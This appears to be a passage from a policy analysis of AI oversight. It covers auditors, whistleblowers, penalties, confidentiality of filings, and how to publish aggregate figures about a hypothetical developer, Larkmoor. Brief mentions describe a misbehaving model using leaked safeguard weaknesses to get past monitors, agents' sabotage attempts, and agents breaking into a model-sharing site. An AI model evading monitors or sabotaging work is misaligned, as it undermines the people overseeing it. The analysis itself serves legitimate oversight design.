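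The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if the plant still chose its auditor, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. Illinois lets the company choose its auditor, subject to rules on competence and conflicts of interest much like the safeguards that failed in Gujarat.

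AI audits differ from pollution audits in ways that could weaken the effect. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later, but nobody can rerun last quarter's research, so a repeat check has to rely on records. Only a handful of firms may be able to audit a frontier developer, which would make random assignment less meaningful and give each client more influence over its auditor. An auditor whose only work was for six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% of its revenue from each.

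ARI's plan uses much of the same logic. Developers would pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. The plan would limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer, require auditors to rotate, and restrict moves between auditors and the companies they examine. The government would do all the examinations at first. If enough capable private firms emerged, each developer would eventually have two auditors for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. A large difference between their findings would prompt a review. The comparison would be useful because the auditor picked by the company would know that someone else would check the same work.

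### People inside the company

An employee may know that a figure is false months before an auditor arrives. SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees who disclose a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

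This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who reviews AI-written code may not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. The protection applies to disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain managers, but not to OES, which receives the company's summaries. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency. An engineer who knew that a summary was misleading would probably be protected, but one who only thought that a drop in human review was dangerous might not be.

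California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents all three as ways Illinois goes beyond California. The firm also notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. New York's general labour law, however, protects workers, including many contractors, who report violations or serious public dangers.

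Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. In large cases, the US stock market regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. At those rates, a $1 million fine would earn a whistleblower at most $300,000, which may not tempt a well-paid researcher with valuable shares in the company. Low fines therefore make violations less likely to be detected, as well as doing less to deter them.

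In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who attends meetings and reads the logs could notice that staff had started calling more changes "minor", which an annual auditor might miss. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such access, and point to the US agencies that supervise nuclear plants and national banks.

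METR's work at Anthropic showed the value of inside access and its main weakness, which was that the company could cut non-public information from what METR published. An embedded evaluator should have a legal right to send the regulator an unedited report, and the company shouldn't be able to end the arrangement because it dislikes the contents. Evaluators who stay a long time may come to see their hosts as colleagues. Rotating them would help, but it would also mean replacing people just as they had learned how the company works.

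### Punishment and candour

A common objection is that punishment makes people less candid. If a wrong number can send an officer to prison, lawyers will remove everything the law doesn't require, and engineers will stop writing down their doubts. Penalties that depend on what officers knew give companies another reason not to look for problems, because the officers can then truthfully say they knew of none.

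The objection is good but applies mostly to poorly targeted penalties. A regulator can require the tests, so that companies can't avoid bad news by not running them. It can also punish false statements heavily while protecting companies that report bad news truthfully or correct mistakes promptly, as ARI proposes. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report. This protection should cover only the act of reporting, because if it also covered the underlying harm, a company could escape a lawsuit over that harm by reporting it first.

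US aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule can report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules. The aviation regulator may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes.

California and New York let companies amend incident reports when they learn more, but neither law says how a correction affects the penalty for the original error. A clearer rule would protect a company from penalties if it corrected a filing within, say, ten days of finding the mistake. The protection would have to end once the regulator had asked about the figure or the company knew that someone had reported the mistake. Otherwise companies could file flattering numbers and correct them only when they were about to get caught.

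Officials should also track whether the errors corrected in a company's reports had made it look better or worse than it is. Honest mistakes should sometimes make it look worse. If errors in either direction were equally likely, ten in a row that made the company look better would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

Under such a rule, if Larkmoor found the unlogged tool itself and promptly corrected its reported review rate from 84% to 54%, it would pay nothing for the wrong number. It would still have to explain how 1,800 changes entered its training pipeline without expert review. If its own safety framework required those reviews, it could face a penalty for skipping them.

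## Keeping filed reports secret

A more accurate filing from Larkmoor is also more valuable to someone who shouldn't have it. American law protects filings fairly well from newspapers and rival companies that request them, but much less well from hackers.

### Who would want the filing

| What a filing could reveal | Who would gain most | How they could use it | What an official needs |
|---|---|---|---|
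| Research methods | Rival companies, including foreign ones | Copy a method without paying for the failed experiments | Which stage of research has changed |
| Division of computing power | Rivals | Spot a new training run months before release, or speed up to match it | Shares and totals |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Foreign intelligence services | Decide which company's model is worth stealing | Test scores and dates |
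| Weaknesses in safeguards | Hackers, disloyal staff, a misbehaving model | Get past the monitors | How often the monitors fail, and whether the company has fixed the fault |

A detailed filing, if stolen, could show a spy where and how to break into a developer's data centres. The reporting scheme that Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 includes cybersecurity items that only governments would receive, among them the location of the data centres used for training, the hardware in them, and known flaws in that hardware and its software.

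Other figures would be embarrassing but not dangerous to disclose. Learning that expert review of Larkmoor's pipeline changes had fallen from 88% to 54% would not help a rival build a better model, but customers and members of Congress might be very interested. Ideally the law would protect only the dangerous information, but the main federal rule on public access hardly distinguishes between the two.

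### The Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information it got from someone else. From 1974, many courts treated information as confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. From 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington applied this test only to information that companies had to file. Information they volunteered was easier to withhold, so AI companies' figures would have been more open to disclosure under a mandatory reporting scheme than under a voluntary one.

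That changed with the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food stamps every year from 2005 to 2010. A trial judge accepted that the figures could help a shop's competitors but wasn't convinced that the harm would be substantial, and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the Act doesn't mention competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The vote was 6 to 3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The dissenters wanted companies to show at least some harm.

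Under the old test, Larkmoor would have struggled to show that a competitor could profit from its review rate. Now it would mainly have to show that it keeps the figure private and that the agency promised to do the same. The Court left open whether that promise is necessary, so a reporting law should include one. The information must also be "commercial". A computing budget clearly is, but a count of agents' sabotage attempts is more debatable.

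Anthropic couldn't use the exemption to keep its published index secret, since the Court noted that information can hardly be confidential "if its owner shares it freely". This gives companies a small reason not to publish.

The exemption allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. Winning helped the shops because the government had already said it would not release their figures unless a court ordered it to. Since 2016, agencies have generally had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they can withhold it. The newspaper made its request before that rule existed, and lower courts have disagreed about whether the rule brings back part of the competitive-harm test.

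A reporting law could avoid most of these problems by including its own secrecy clause, as the Defense Production Act does. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for material that another statute requires agencies to withhold.

### When the government must pay for publishing

A government that promises to keep a filing secret and later publishes it may have to pay compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that the chemical company Monsanto had filed to get its pesticides approved. The data had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay if it takes them. Whether publication counted as a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto filed.

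| When Monsanto filed | What pesticide law said about the data | If the government published |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not disclose trade secrets | Possibly a taking, with payment due |
| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could release health and safety data | No taking |

The separate Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. The Court said this was "not a guarantee of confidentiality", so it didn't help Monsanto with the oldest data. Monsanto also couldn't block publication in advance, because it could sue for compensation afterwards.

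Suppose Congress promised complete secrecy for AI filings in 2027 and withdrew the promise in 2029. The government might have to compensate companies for publishing trade secrets they filed in those first two years, but probably not for those they filed later. It would be cheaper to say in the original law which figures officials may publish.

However, advance warning may not be enough. The Court reasoned in part that Monsanto had chosen to hand over its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. An American AI company needs no permission to do research, so it would get nothing in return for its filing. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to file the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. The companies knew this before they filed, but a federal appeals court still struck down the law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002).

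This risk applies mainly to research methods and perhaps computing plans. The definition of a trade secret in the Monsanto case covers information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who don't have it. Larkmoor gets no such advantage from hiding a low review rate. Takings law therefore includes the distinction that is largely absent from Exemption 4, and Congress could probably reserve the right to publish review rates without paying compensation.

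### California and New York

Both states let a company redact the safety documents it has to publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. No official has to approve the redactions first.

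California exempts the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk from its public-records law. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the state must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". The New York State Senate's text requires only "all reasonable precautions" and allows access by staff "authorized to know". When California shares an incident report, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York's office "may consider" them.

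New York's exemption may also contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use risk under section 1421 of the Act, but companies file their summaries under section 1422. The drafters probably copied California's wording, moved the duty to a different section and forgot to update the reference. A newspaper could argue that the summaries are therefore open to the public. The state would have a good answer, since section 1422 itself provides that companies submit them confidentially, but correcting the section number would be simpler.

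New York also says that reports it sends to other government bodies stay exempt from its own freedom-of-information law. But it can't exempt a copy held by a federal agency from the federal Freedom of Information Act. To withhold that copy, the agency would have to rely on Exemption 4, and a court might ask whether New York's promise of secrecy counts when someone requests the report from a federal agency.

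### Forced publication and free speech

A law that made companies publish their figures could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres opposed to abortion. California had required licensed centres to tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. Courts apply a lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), when a business must give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. The Court held that this test didn't cover the California notice.

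A later case concerned California's AB 587, which made large social media companies report to the state how their terms of service defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, and how much content they had flagged in each. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* lists the categories. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The trial judge upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*, according to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta*, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The court objected that every report would make a company reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues", a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) on Eric Goldman's blog. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

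An AI company could make the same argument against publishing a safety case, since people disagree about whether its models could cause a catastrophe and whether its human oversight is "meaningful". It would have more trouble objecting to a count. If experts reviewed 2,700 of 5,000 changes, that is a fact, even if people disagree about what it implies. Congress would therefore be safer requiring companies to publish measurements rather than judgements.

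Requiring a confidential filing probably carries less constitutional risk than requiring publication, because the company doesn't have to deliver a message to the public. Businesses already file tax returns and answer bank examiners' questions, and courts don't usually treat this as forced speech. The availability of confidential filing could even count against a publication rule. When a court applies its strictest test, the government has to show that a narrower law wouldn't have achieved its aim, and a company could point out that officials would learn just as much from a private report.

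There are good arguments that confidential filing would not remove the objections to AB 587. Companies also sent their reports under that law to a government official, the attorney general, although he then had to publish them. A company that must reveal its opinion to an official is still being made to reveal it, even if the public never sees it. Critics of AB 587 thought its real purpose was to let officials pressure companies. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who described the law as "using that transparency as a weapon to pressure companies". Confidential filings would allow the same pressure, and fewer people would be able to notice it.

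Mandatory publication may also be easier to defend in court than the X case suggests. Goldman, who criticised AB 587 while it was still a bill, thinks the Supreme Court is increasingly signalling that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial speech, which would bring such speech closer to the lenient *Zauderer* test. Listed companies have had to publish financial reports since the 1930s. Lawmakers may have good reasons to keep AI filings confidential, but the Constitution may not require it.

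### Keeping thieves out

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which listed companies send their filings to the SEC. They took thousands of files, including "test filings", which companies upload to check that the real filing will go through. Some of these test filings contained real, unpublished results.

According to the criminal charges, one company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 pm on 19 May 2016, and the hackers copied it six minutes later. A trader then bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before it announced its results at 4.02 pm. The SEC alleged that the group traded ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The law didn't prevent the break-in or the trading, though both were serious crimes.

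The SEC found and patched the weakness in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen files. It told the public the next month. Jay Clayton, who now runs President Trump's AI task force, was the SEC's chairman at the time.

Stolen AI filings could do damage for longer than stolen financial results. A company's results stop being secret when it announces them, but a weakness in Larkmoor's monitors stays useful to an attacker until Larkmoor fixes it. The theft would also be harder to discover, because the EDGAR traders left records of their purchases, while a foreign intelligence service could use what it read without making any trades.

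The best protection is to collect less. The SEC, for example, didn't need real results in a test filing. A thief who stole Larkmoor's six-row table would learn that its agents use far more computing than before, but not what they have discovered. But an official who has only the table can't tell why expert review fell.

One solution is to give different people different amounts of detail. Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies could send information about dangerous capabilities to some agencies and not others. Within an agency, all analysts might see Larkmoor's table, while only two or three read the description of a particular weakness. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending the files with the encrypted transfer tools that auditors already use. These would be a clear improvement on the email inbox that BIS planned for its notifications.

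The most sensitive records don't have to leave the company. An examiner could read them at Larkmoor's offices and take away only a conclusion, so a thief who broke into the agency would find very little. But Larkmoor could alter the records after the examiner left. To make changes detectable, Larkmoor could give the agency a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents that would almost certainly change if anyone edited even one character. If the file and the code no longer matched a year later, the examiner would know that someone had changed the file. The hash wouldn't show whether the file was accurate in the first place.

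Reading on site would also give the public even less chance of finding out what the examiner had seen, because the Freedom of Information Act generally doesn't cover records that an agency never obtained.

Classified storage would be much safer than an ordinary government network, but only people with security clearances could use it. An agency might wait months for a new engineer's clearance, and most state officials and academics couldn't read the files at all. Classified storage would also protect only the government's copy, since Larkmoor would still keep records on its own computers. It makes sense for a filing that describes help with a biological weapon, but it would be excessive for one that reports a review rate.

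Each extra copy of a report can leak, so the law should require a written reason for each transfer and a record of who opened the file. The receiving agency should have to follow the same rules as the sender. An authorised reader could still leak the report, but these rules would narrow down who could have done it.

A reasonable arrangement would keep the figures on a secure but unclassified system, leave descriptions of methods and weaknesses at the company, and use classified storage only for information about weapons and foreign intelligence. Inspecting the descriptions at the company would take more staff time than reading emailed reports, which would be hard for an agency as small as CAISI.

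### What secrecy costs

The trial judge in the Monsanto case seemed to think that the public didn't need to see the test data, because the government's decision to approve a pesticide was enough reassurance. The Supreme Court replied that Congress, not the courts, should decide how much disclosure the public needs. The judge's argument is weaker for AI research, because officials don't approve the research. If they receive Larkmoor's filing and say nothing, the public can't tell whether they found it harmless or never read it. Silicon Valley Bank's investors likewise couldn't tell what the Federal Reserve's silence meant.

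Keeping filed reports secret is a bigger problem if the rules are secret too. The White House decided to share its August 2026 testing framework with only a small group of companies. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a statement from ARI, called for public rules. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that a rulebook restrains companies only "if people outside those companies know what the rules are". He compared AI with banking, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation.

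ARI's own plan would keep companies' automation figures confidential, but this doesn't contradict Carson's point. A judge or a congressional committee can compare a secret filing with public rules to see whether the agency did its job, but if the rules are secret too, outsiders can't tell what the agency was supposed to do. Hiding the standard that Larkmoor's monitors have to meet is much harder to justify than hiding a weakness in them, which is easy to defend.

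Secrecy would also mean that only a few officials knew how far automation had gone across the industry, since each company could only guess at its rivals' figures. If AI came to lead 80% of the research at three companies, those officials could quietly steer government contracts to the leading company, or press all three to go faster for military reasons, before Congress or the public knew there was a decision to make.

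Defenders of secrecy can reply that publishing such a figure might start a race, a danger that Charnock and colleagues take seriously. They can add that the public already relies on officials to handle military secrets. But inspectors general and congressional committees can read the intelligence agencies' secret files, and a new AI office should have the same oversight. An inspector general could pick ten worrying filings a year and check what the staff did about each one.

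Secrecy could also expire unless a company renews it. BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 1410* describes a bill that would make organisations re-apply periodically to keep their filings exempt from disclosure. The bill passed the state Assembly in March 2026. It isn't clear that it would affect AI companies' risk summaries, which have their own exemption, but periodic renewal would suit those summaries too. A three-year-old computing plan is probably of little use to a rival, so a company might not bother to re-apply to keep it secret.

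Congress is the hardest recipient to hold to secrecy. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't allow an agency to withhold records from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in the chamber. A member could therefore read Larkmoor's filing aloud on the House floor. Companies will see this as a reason to keep Congress's copy short, but the same protection would let a member reveal a filing that the regulator had suppressed.

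## What the public would be told, and when

Relying on a member of Congress to read a filing aloud would be a haphazard way to inform the public that Larkmoor had cut back on human review. A government can instead publish companies' figures after a delay, combine them, or remove the companies' names. But an AI regulator might have figures from only six companies, which would make it hard to hide which company a figure came from. Some figures would also be too old to help the public by the time they were safe to publish.

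### Waiting before publishing

Delay works when a fact loses its commercial value faster than its public value. Suppose Larkmoor tells the regulator in April about a large training run planned for August. In April a rival could use this to bring its own run forward. A year later the run is over and the rival has little to gain, but a researcher studying how quickly companies scale up can still use the plan. If its value to rivals halved every three months and its value to the public every twelve, then after a year it would keep about 6% of its commercial value and half of its public value. (Both rates are invented.)

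Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay in publishing one sensitive fact, which is how an internal model is related to the company's public ones. Regulators and auditors would learn this before the public does, as has happened with documents released alongside new models. Tying publication to a model's release wouldn't work for Larkmoor, which releases nothing, so the law would also need to set a deadline for publication.

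Fast progress could reverse the usual pattern, because the public needs some figures as a warning. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a figure published a year late will be too low by a factor of about eight.

Some secrets might also stay valuable longer than others. Plans for computing power would go out of date sooner than a method for training better research agents, which could still help a company that had fallen far behind. If the regulator published everything after a year, it would warn the public too late and still give that company a usable method.

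The delay should therefore depend on the type of fact. Rivals would gain little from knowing Larkmoor's review rate, so the regulator could publish it within weeks. It could publish computing plans after the run ends, and should probably never publish methods.

### A one-year deadline for clinical trials

US law already has a delayed-publication rule for medical research. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of taking the last of the trial's main measurements. If regulators haven't yet approved the product, sponsors can get a "certificate of delay" that lets them postpone posting while the results are most sensitive.

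The government didn't put a detailed rule into effect until 2017, and until then people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018. In a 2020 Lancet study, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 316,342 trials on the registry as of 16 September 2019. They excluded 666 trials with certificates of delay and found 4,209 whose results were due.

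| Results | Trials | Share of those due |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. After adjusting for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government were reported on time least often, at 31.4%. These figures are from 2019, and compliance may have changed since.

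The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, so a sponsor a year late with one trial could have owed over $3.65 million. But DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that regulators had enforced it, which they thought might explain the poor record. An AI regulator could avoid much of the problem by publishing from the filings it already holds. Larkmoor could then delay publication only by failing to file, which the regulator would notice.

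DeVito and colleagues could do the study because the registry is public. They could see which trials were overdue, and they set up a website that tracks each sponsor by name. They suggest that this kind of public audit may help until regulators enforce the law. However, one field in the registry is secret for commercial reasons, so they had to leave out any trial whose coverage under the law depended on that field.

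An AI regulator could publish a list of the companies that have to file reports, with the date each report was due and the date it arrived. The list would reveal almost nothing to a rival, and anyone could see when a report was missing.

### Adding companies together

An aggregate release combines companies' figures so that no single company's figure is shown. Hiding individual figures is harder with few companies because each one can subtract its own figure from the total. Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish, for example, the total sales of all the mining companies in a region.

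Many agencies use the p-percent rule to decide whether a total is safe. Call the total X, the largest company's figure x₁ and the second-largest x₂. The agency withholds the total if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The second-largest company can make the closest estimate of a rival's figure. It subtracts its own figure from the total, and the remainder, X − x₂, is the most the largest company's figure could be. This estimate is too high by the combined figures of all the smaller companies, X − x₁ − x₂. The rule requires that error to be at least p percent of the largest company's figure. If the largest company is safe from the second-largest, every other company is safe from any single rival.

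Suppose companies report how many million hours of computing their research agents used, and p is 10. Both cases are invented.

| | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 50, 45, 3 | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 |
| Total (X) | 98 | 100 |
| Second company's estimate of the largest (X − x₂) | 53 | 70 |
| Error | 3, or 6% of 50 | 30, or 75% of 40 |
| Smallest error allowed | 5 | 4 |
| Decision | Withhold | Publish |

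With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly, so under the rule the regulator would always withhold the total. With six companies, the regulator could often publish one overall total, but perhaps not a breakdown by ARI's four categories of research. Two companies might do nearly all the automated work in one category, and the regulator would then have to withhold that category's total.

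The rule also assumes that, before the total is published, companies can estimate each other's figures only to within 100%, according to *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter in a US government guide to statistical confidentiality. AI companies can probably do better, since they hire each other's staff and can see new data centres being built. If the second company in the five-company case could estimate the three smaller figures to within 10%, it would know their sum of 30 to within 3. It could then estimate the largest figure, 40, to within 3, or 7.5%. A stricter version of the rule accounts for such knowledge and would withhold the total.

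Voluntary publication weakens the protection further. If the companies with 30, 15 and 10 published their own figures, anyone could calculate that the largest company's figure was at most 45, which is only 12.5% above the true figure. If the smallest company published too, anyone could calculate the exact figure. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on protecting business statistics, describes an extreme case in which 99 of 100 companies are listed on a stock market and have to publish their figures, so anyone can work out the last company's figure from the total. The regulator would need to repeat its safety check whenever a company published something new.

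Percentages need a separate check because they can't exceed 100. If AI led an average of 90% of research across six companies, the six shares would add up to 540 percentage points. Any five could account for at most 500, so every company's share must be at least 40%.

Agencies can tell the public which rule they use but should keep the value of p secret. Suppose an outsider uses the published totals to work out that a withheld figure is between 80 and 120. If the outsider also knows that the agency protects withheld figures by exactly 20% in each direction, they can deduce that the figure is 100.

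### Subtracting one total from another

A total that is safe by itself can still expose a company when someone compares it with another total. Suppose the five companies above publish a total of 100 in one quarter. In the next quarter their total rises to 106 and Larkmoor joins with 24, so the regulator publishes 130. This total easily passes the p-percent rule. But an outsider who guesses that the original five grew by 5% will estimate Larkmoor's figure at 25, about 4% too high.

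The regulator might try to help researchers by publishing the second quarter's total both with and without Larkmoor. Anyone could then subtract 106 from 130 to get Larkmoor's exact figure, 24. Revising the previous quarter's total to include Larkmoor's earlier figure would reveal that figure in the same way.

Two regulators could accidentally reveal a company's figure by publishing totals for overlapping groups. Larkmoor, for example, would file under ARI's federal plan but not in California. If California published a total for the other five companies and the federal regulator published one for all six, the difference would be Larkmoor's figure. The regulators would have to check their totals together before publishing, and might have to withhold one to protect the company's figure.

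Publishing an index avoids part of this problem because it shows growth instead of size. The regulator sets the first quarter at 100 and compares only companies that filed in both quarters. The original five grew from 100 to 106, so the index rises to 106, and Larkmoor has no effect on it. If the total for all six companies then grows 10%, from 130 to 143, the index rises to 116.6. Larkmoor now affects the growth rate, but the index never shows how much computing the company had when it joined.

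An index can't show whether agents use 2% or 60% of the industry's computing power, and one leaked total would let people convert much of the series back into hours. Rivals would also still see from the index that the industry was speeding up, which could push them to go faster.

### Removing names

Removing names does little to hide companies that everyone knows. Suppose the regulator publishes six rows labelled A to F. People will recognise a company that uses twice as much computing power as any other. If row C jumps in a month when only one company opens a data centre, they will know which company it is. A note that company E sells nothing would identify Larkmoor.

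Incident reports are even easier to trace to a company. Readers would recognise OpenAI in an account of agents breaking into a site where developers share models, even if officials carefully removed its name. California's first anonymised report on critical safety incidents, due by 1 January 2027, could have this problem if it describes individual cases.

If the regulator gives each company the same letter every quarter, someone who identifies company C once can tell which past and future rows belong to it. Changing the letters each quarter would prevent this, but readers could then not tell whether the company with the lowest review rate in one quarter had improved by the next, because its letter would have changed.

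Ranges are usually better than false names. The regulator could publish how many companies had experts review 75% or more of the changes to their training pipelines, how many reviewed 50% to 75%, and so on. Larkmoor's fall from 88% to 54% would move one company down a range. A fall from 74% to 51% wouldn't show, and if all six companies were in one range, readers would know the range for each. Even so, reporting that two of six companies had experts review less than half of these changes would usefully warn the public without directly revealing which two.

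### What the SEC publishes about private funds

The SEC's reporting system for hedge funds, private equity funds and other private funds shows how a regulator can combine confidential filings with regular publication. Since 2012, managers with at least $150 million in private-fund assets have had to file Form PF. The SEC doesn't intend to publish anything that would identify a particular manager or fund, but its staff publishes quarterly statistics, with more than 140 tables on matters such as borrowing and investment in derivatives.

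According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026), the staff combines and rounds figures and replaces risky ones with asterisks. The statistics are usually at least six months old when published. The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* for the second quarter of 2025 includes filings received up to 2 January 2026, 186 days after the quarter ended. The first-quarter edition includes filings received up to 13 November 2025, 227 days after that quarter. A government shutdown that ended on 12 November may explain part of the longer delay.

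Quarterly statistics can also be out of date if the filings behind them are annual. Most fund managers file only once a year. The reported number of private equity funds rose by 1,786 in the last quarter of 2024, then by only four over the next six months, probably because most managers had nothing new to file. If AI companies could choose their own filing schedules, as California allows, quarterly statistics might likewise repeat old figures.

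The statistics still have many users. The financial press follows them, and fund managers may use them to help clients decide where to invest. A council of US financial regulators used the published tables in its 2025 annual report to update an analysis the SEC had prepared for it from the filings a year earlier. So combined figures can sometimes be enough even for officials who can see the confidential ones.

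The SEC started collecting the forms in July 2012 but didn't publish its first statistics until October 2015 (SEC, 2015). An AI regulator should decide what it will publish before the first filings arrive, because three years of AI progress could make the early figures useless to the public.

Form PF's biggest advantage is its number of filers. The tables for the second quarter of 2025 cover 54,206 funds and 4,002 managers. The smallest group of managers listed, those running large liquidity funds (which resemble money-market funds), has 22 members, while an AI regime might cover only six companies. An AI regulator could copy the SEC's timetable, rounding and downloadable data, but with so few companies it would have to publish far fewer tables.

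The SEC also enforced Form PF, announcing settlements in 2018 with 13 managers that had repeatedly failed to file. An AI regulator would need to act on the first missing filing, because a total that left out one of six companies could be badly wrong.

### An annual report or company summaries?

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes an annual report that combines developers' figures. If the 2027 edition came out at the end of March 2028, its oldest figures would be almost 15 months old. The plan applies to a "handful" of developers but doesn't explain how the regulator would stop one from working out another's figures. An annual average alone would hide a rise as steep as Anthropic's in 2026, so the report should also include the change during the year.

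ARI also doesn't specify whether companies or the regulator would write its public summaries on oversight. Charnock and colleagues would let companies write their own high-level public reports. Companies could save work by publishing redacted versions of the confidential reports they already send to California or will send to New York.

Company-written summaries can name the company without the risk that someone will work out its figures by subtraction, but the company chooses the wording. Larkmoor could truthfully write that experts reviewed "most" changes to its training pipeline when the rate was 88%, and again when it was 54%. The law should therefore require a standard range next to the text, and the regulator should check that range against the company's filing.

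Charnock and colleagues worry that named summaries would also let a company defend its internal controls as good enough by pointing to a rival's weaker ones. If Larkmoor reported that experts reviewed 50% to 75% of changes, a company at 76% might feel less need to improve.

| What is published | Citizens | Researchers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named figures after a year | Can judge whether officials acted on a problem | Can compare companies and study trends | Can check a company's past claims, but too late for many decisions |
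| Quarterly index or total | Can see that automation is rising, but not where | Can follow the industry's pace | Can compare a company's own claims with the industry trend |
| Quarterly count of companies in each range | Can ask Congress why oversight has weakened | Can spot large changes | Can ask each company which range it is in |
| ARI's annual combined report | Get an overview, too late for a warning | Get a consistent series if definitions stay the same | Learn little about any one company |
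| Company-written summary | Can compare companies, if the format is standard | Get context that numbers lack | Can question managers about specific claims |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Figures combined across companies could help with accountability, because voters could ask officials what they had done about a fall in oversight. They would do little for competition, because customers who wanted to buy from the most careful company couldn't identify it.

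Researchers have the strongest case for seeing figures that name each company, even if the figures are old. Suppose automation rises sharply at three of six companies while progress speeds up at the other three. The industry totals would show both rising together, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that automation had caused the faster progress. With figures for each company, the researcher could see that the two changes happened at different companies. Company figures would also help researchers estimate the returns to research effort.

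Investors most want current figures for named companies, but those figures are also the most useful to rivals. An investor considering Larkmoor could ask the company privately for its figures and compare them with the published index. A small investor would be less likely to get an answer.

A good timetable would combine these forms. Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, the regulator would publish the list of companies that had filed, how many companies fell in each range for human review, and an index of agents' computing power if the index passed the safety checks. After a year, it would publish selected figures for each named company, leaving out methods, current weaknesses and plans for unfinished runs. Companies would know these rules before filing, which should limit claims for compensation.

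The regulator should also publish a short warning immediately if, say, two or more companies fall into the lowest range for human review. A fixed trigger would take the decision away from officials who might prefer to wait until after an election or a company's stock-market listing. Officials who want to withhold the warning for security reasons should have to explain why to Congress in writing and set a date to review the decision.
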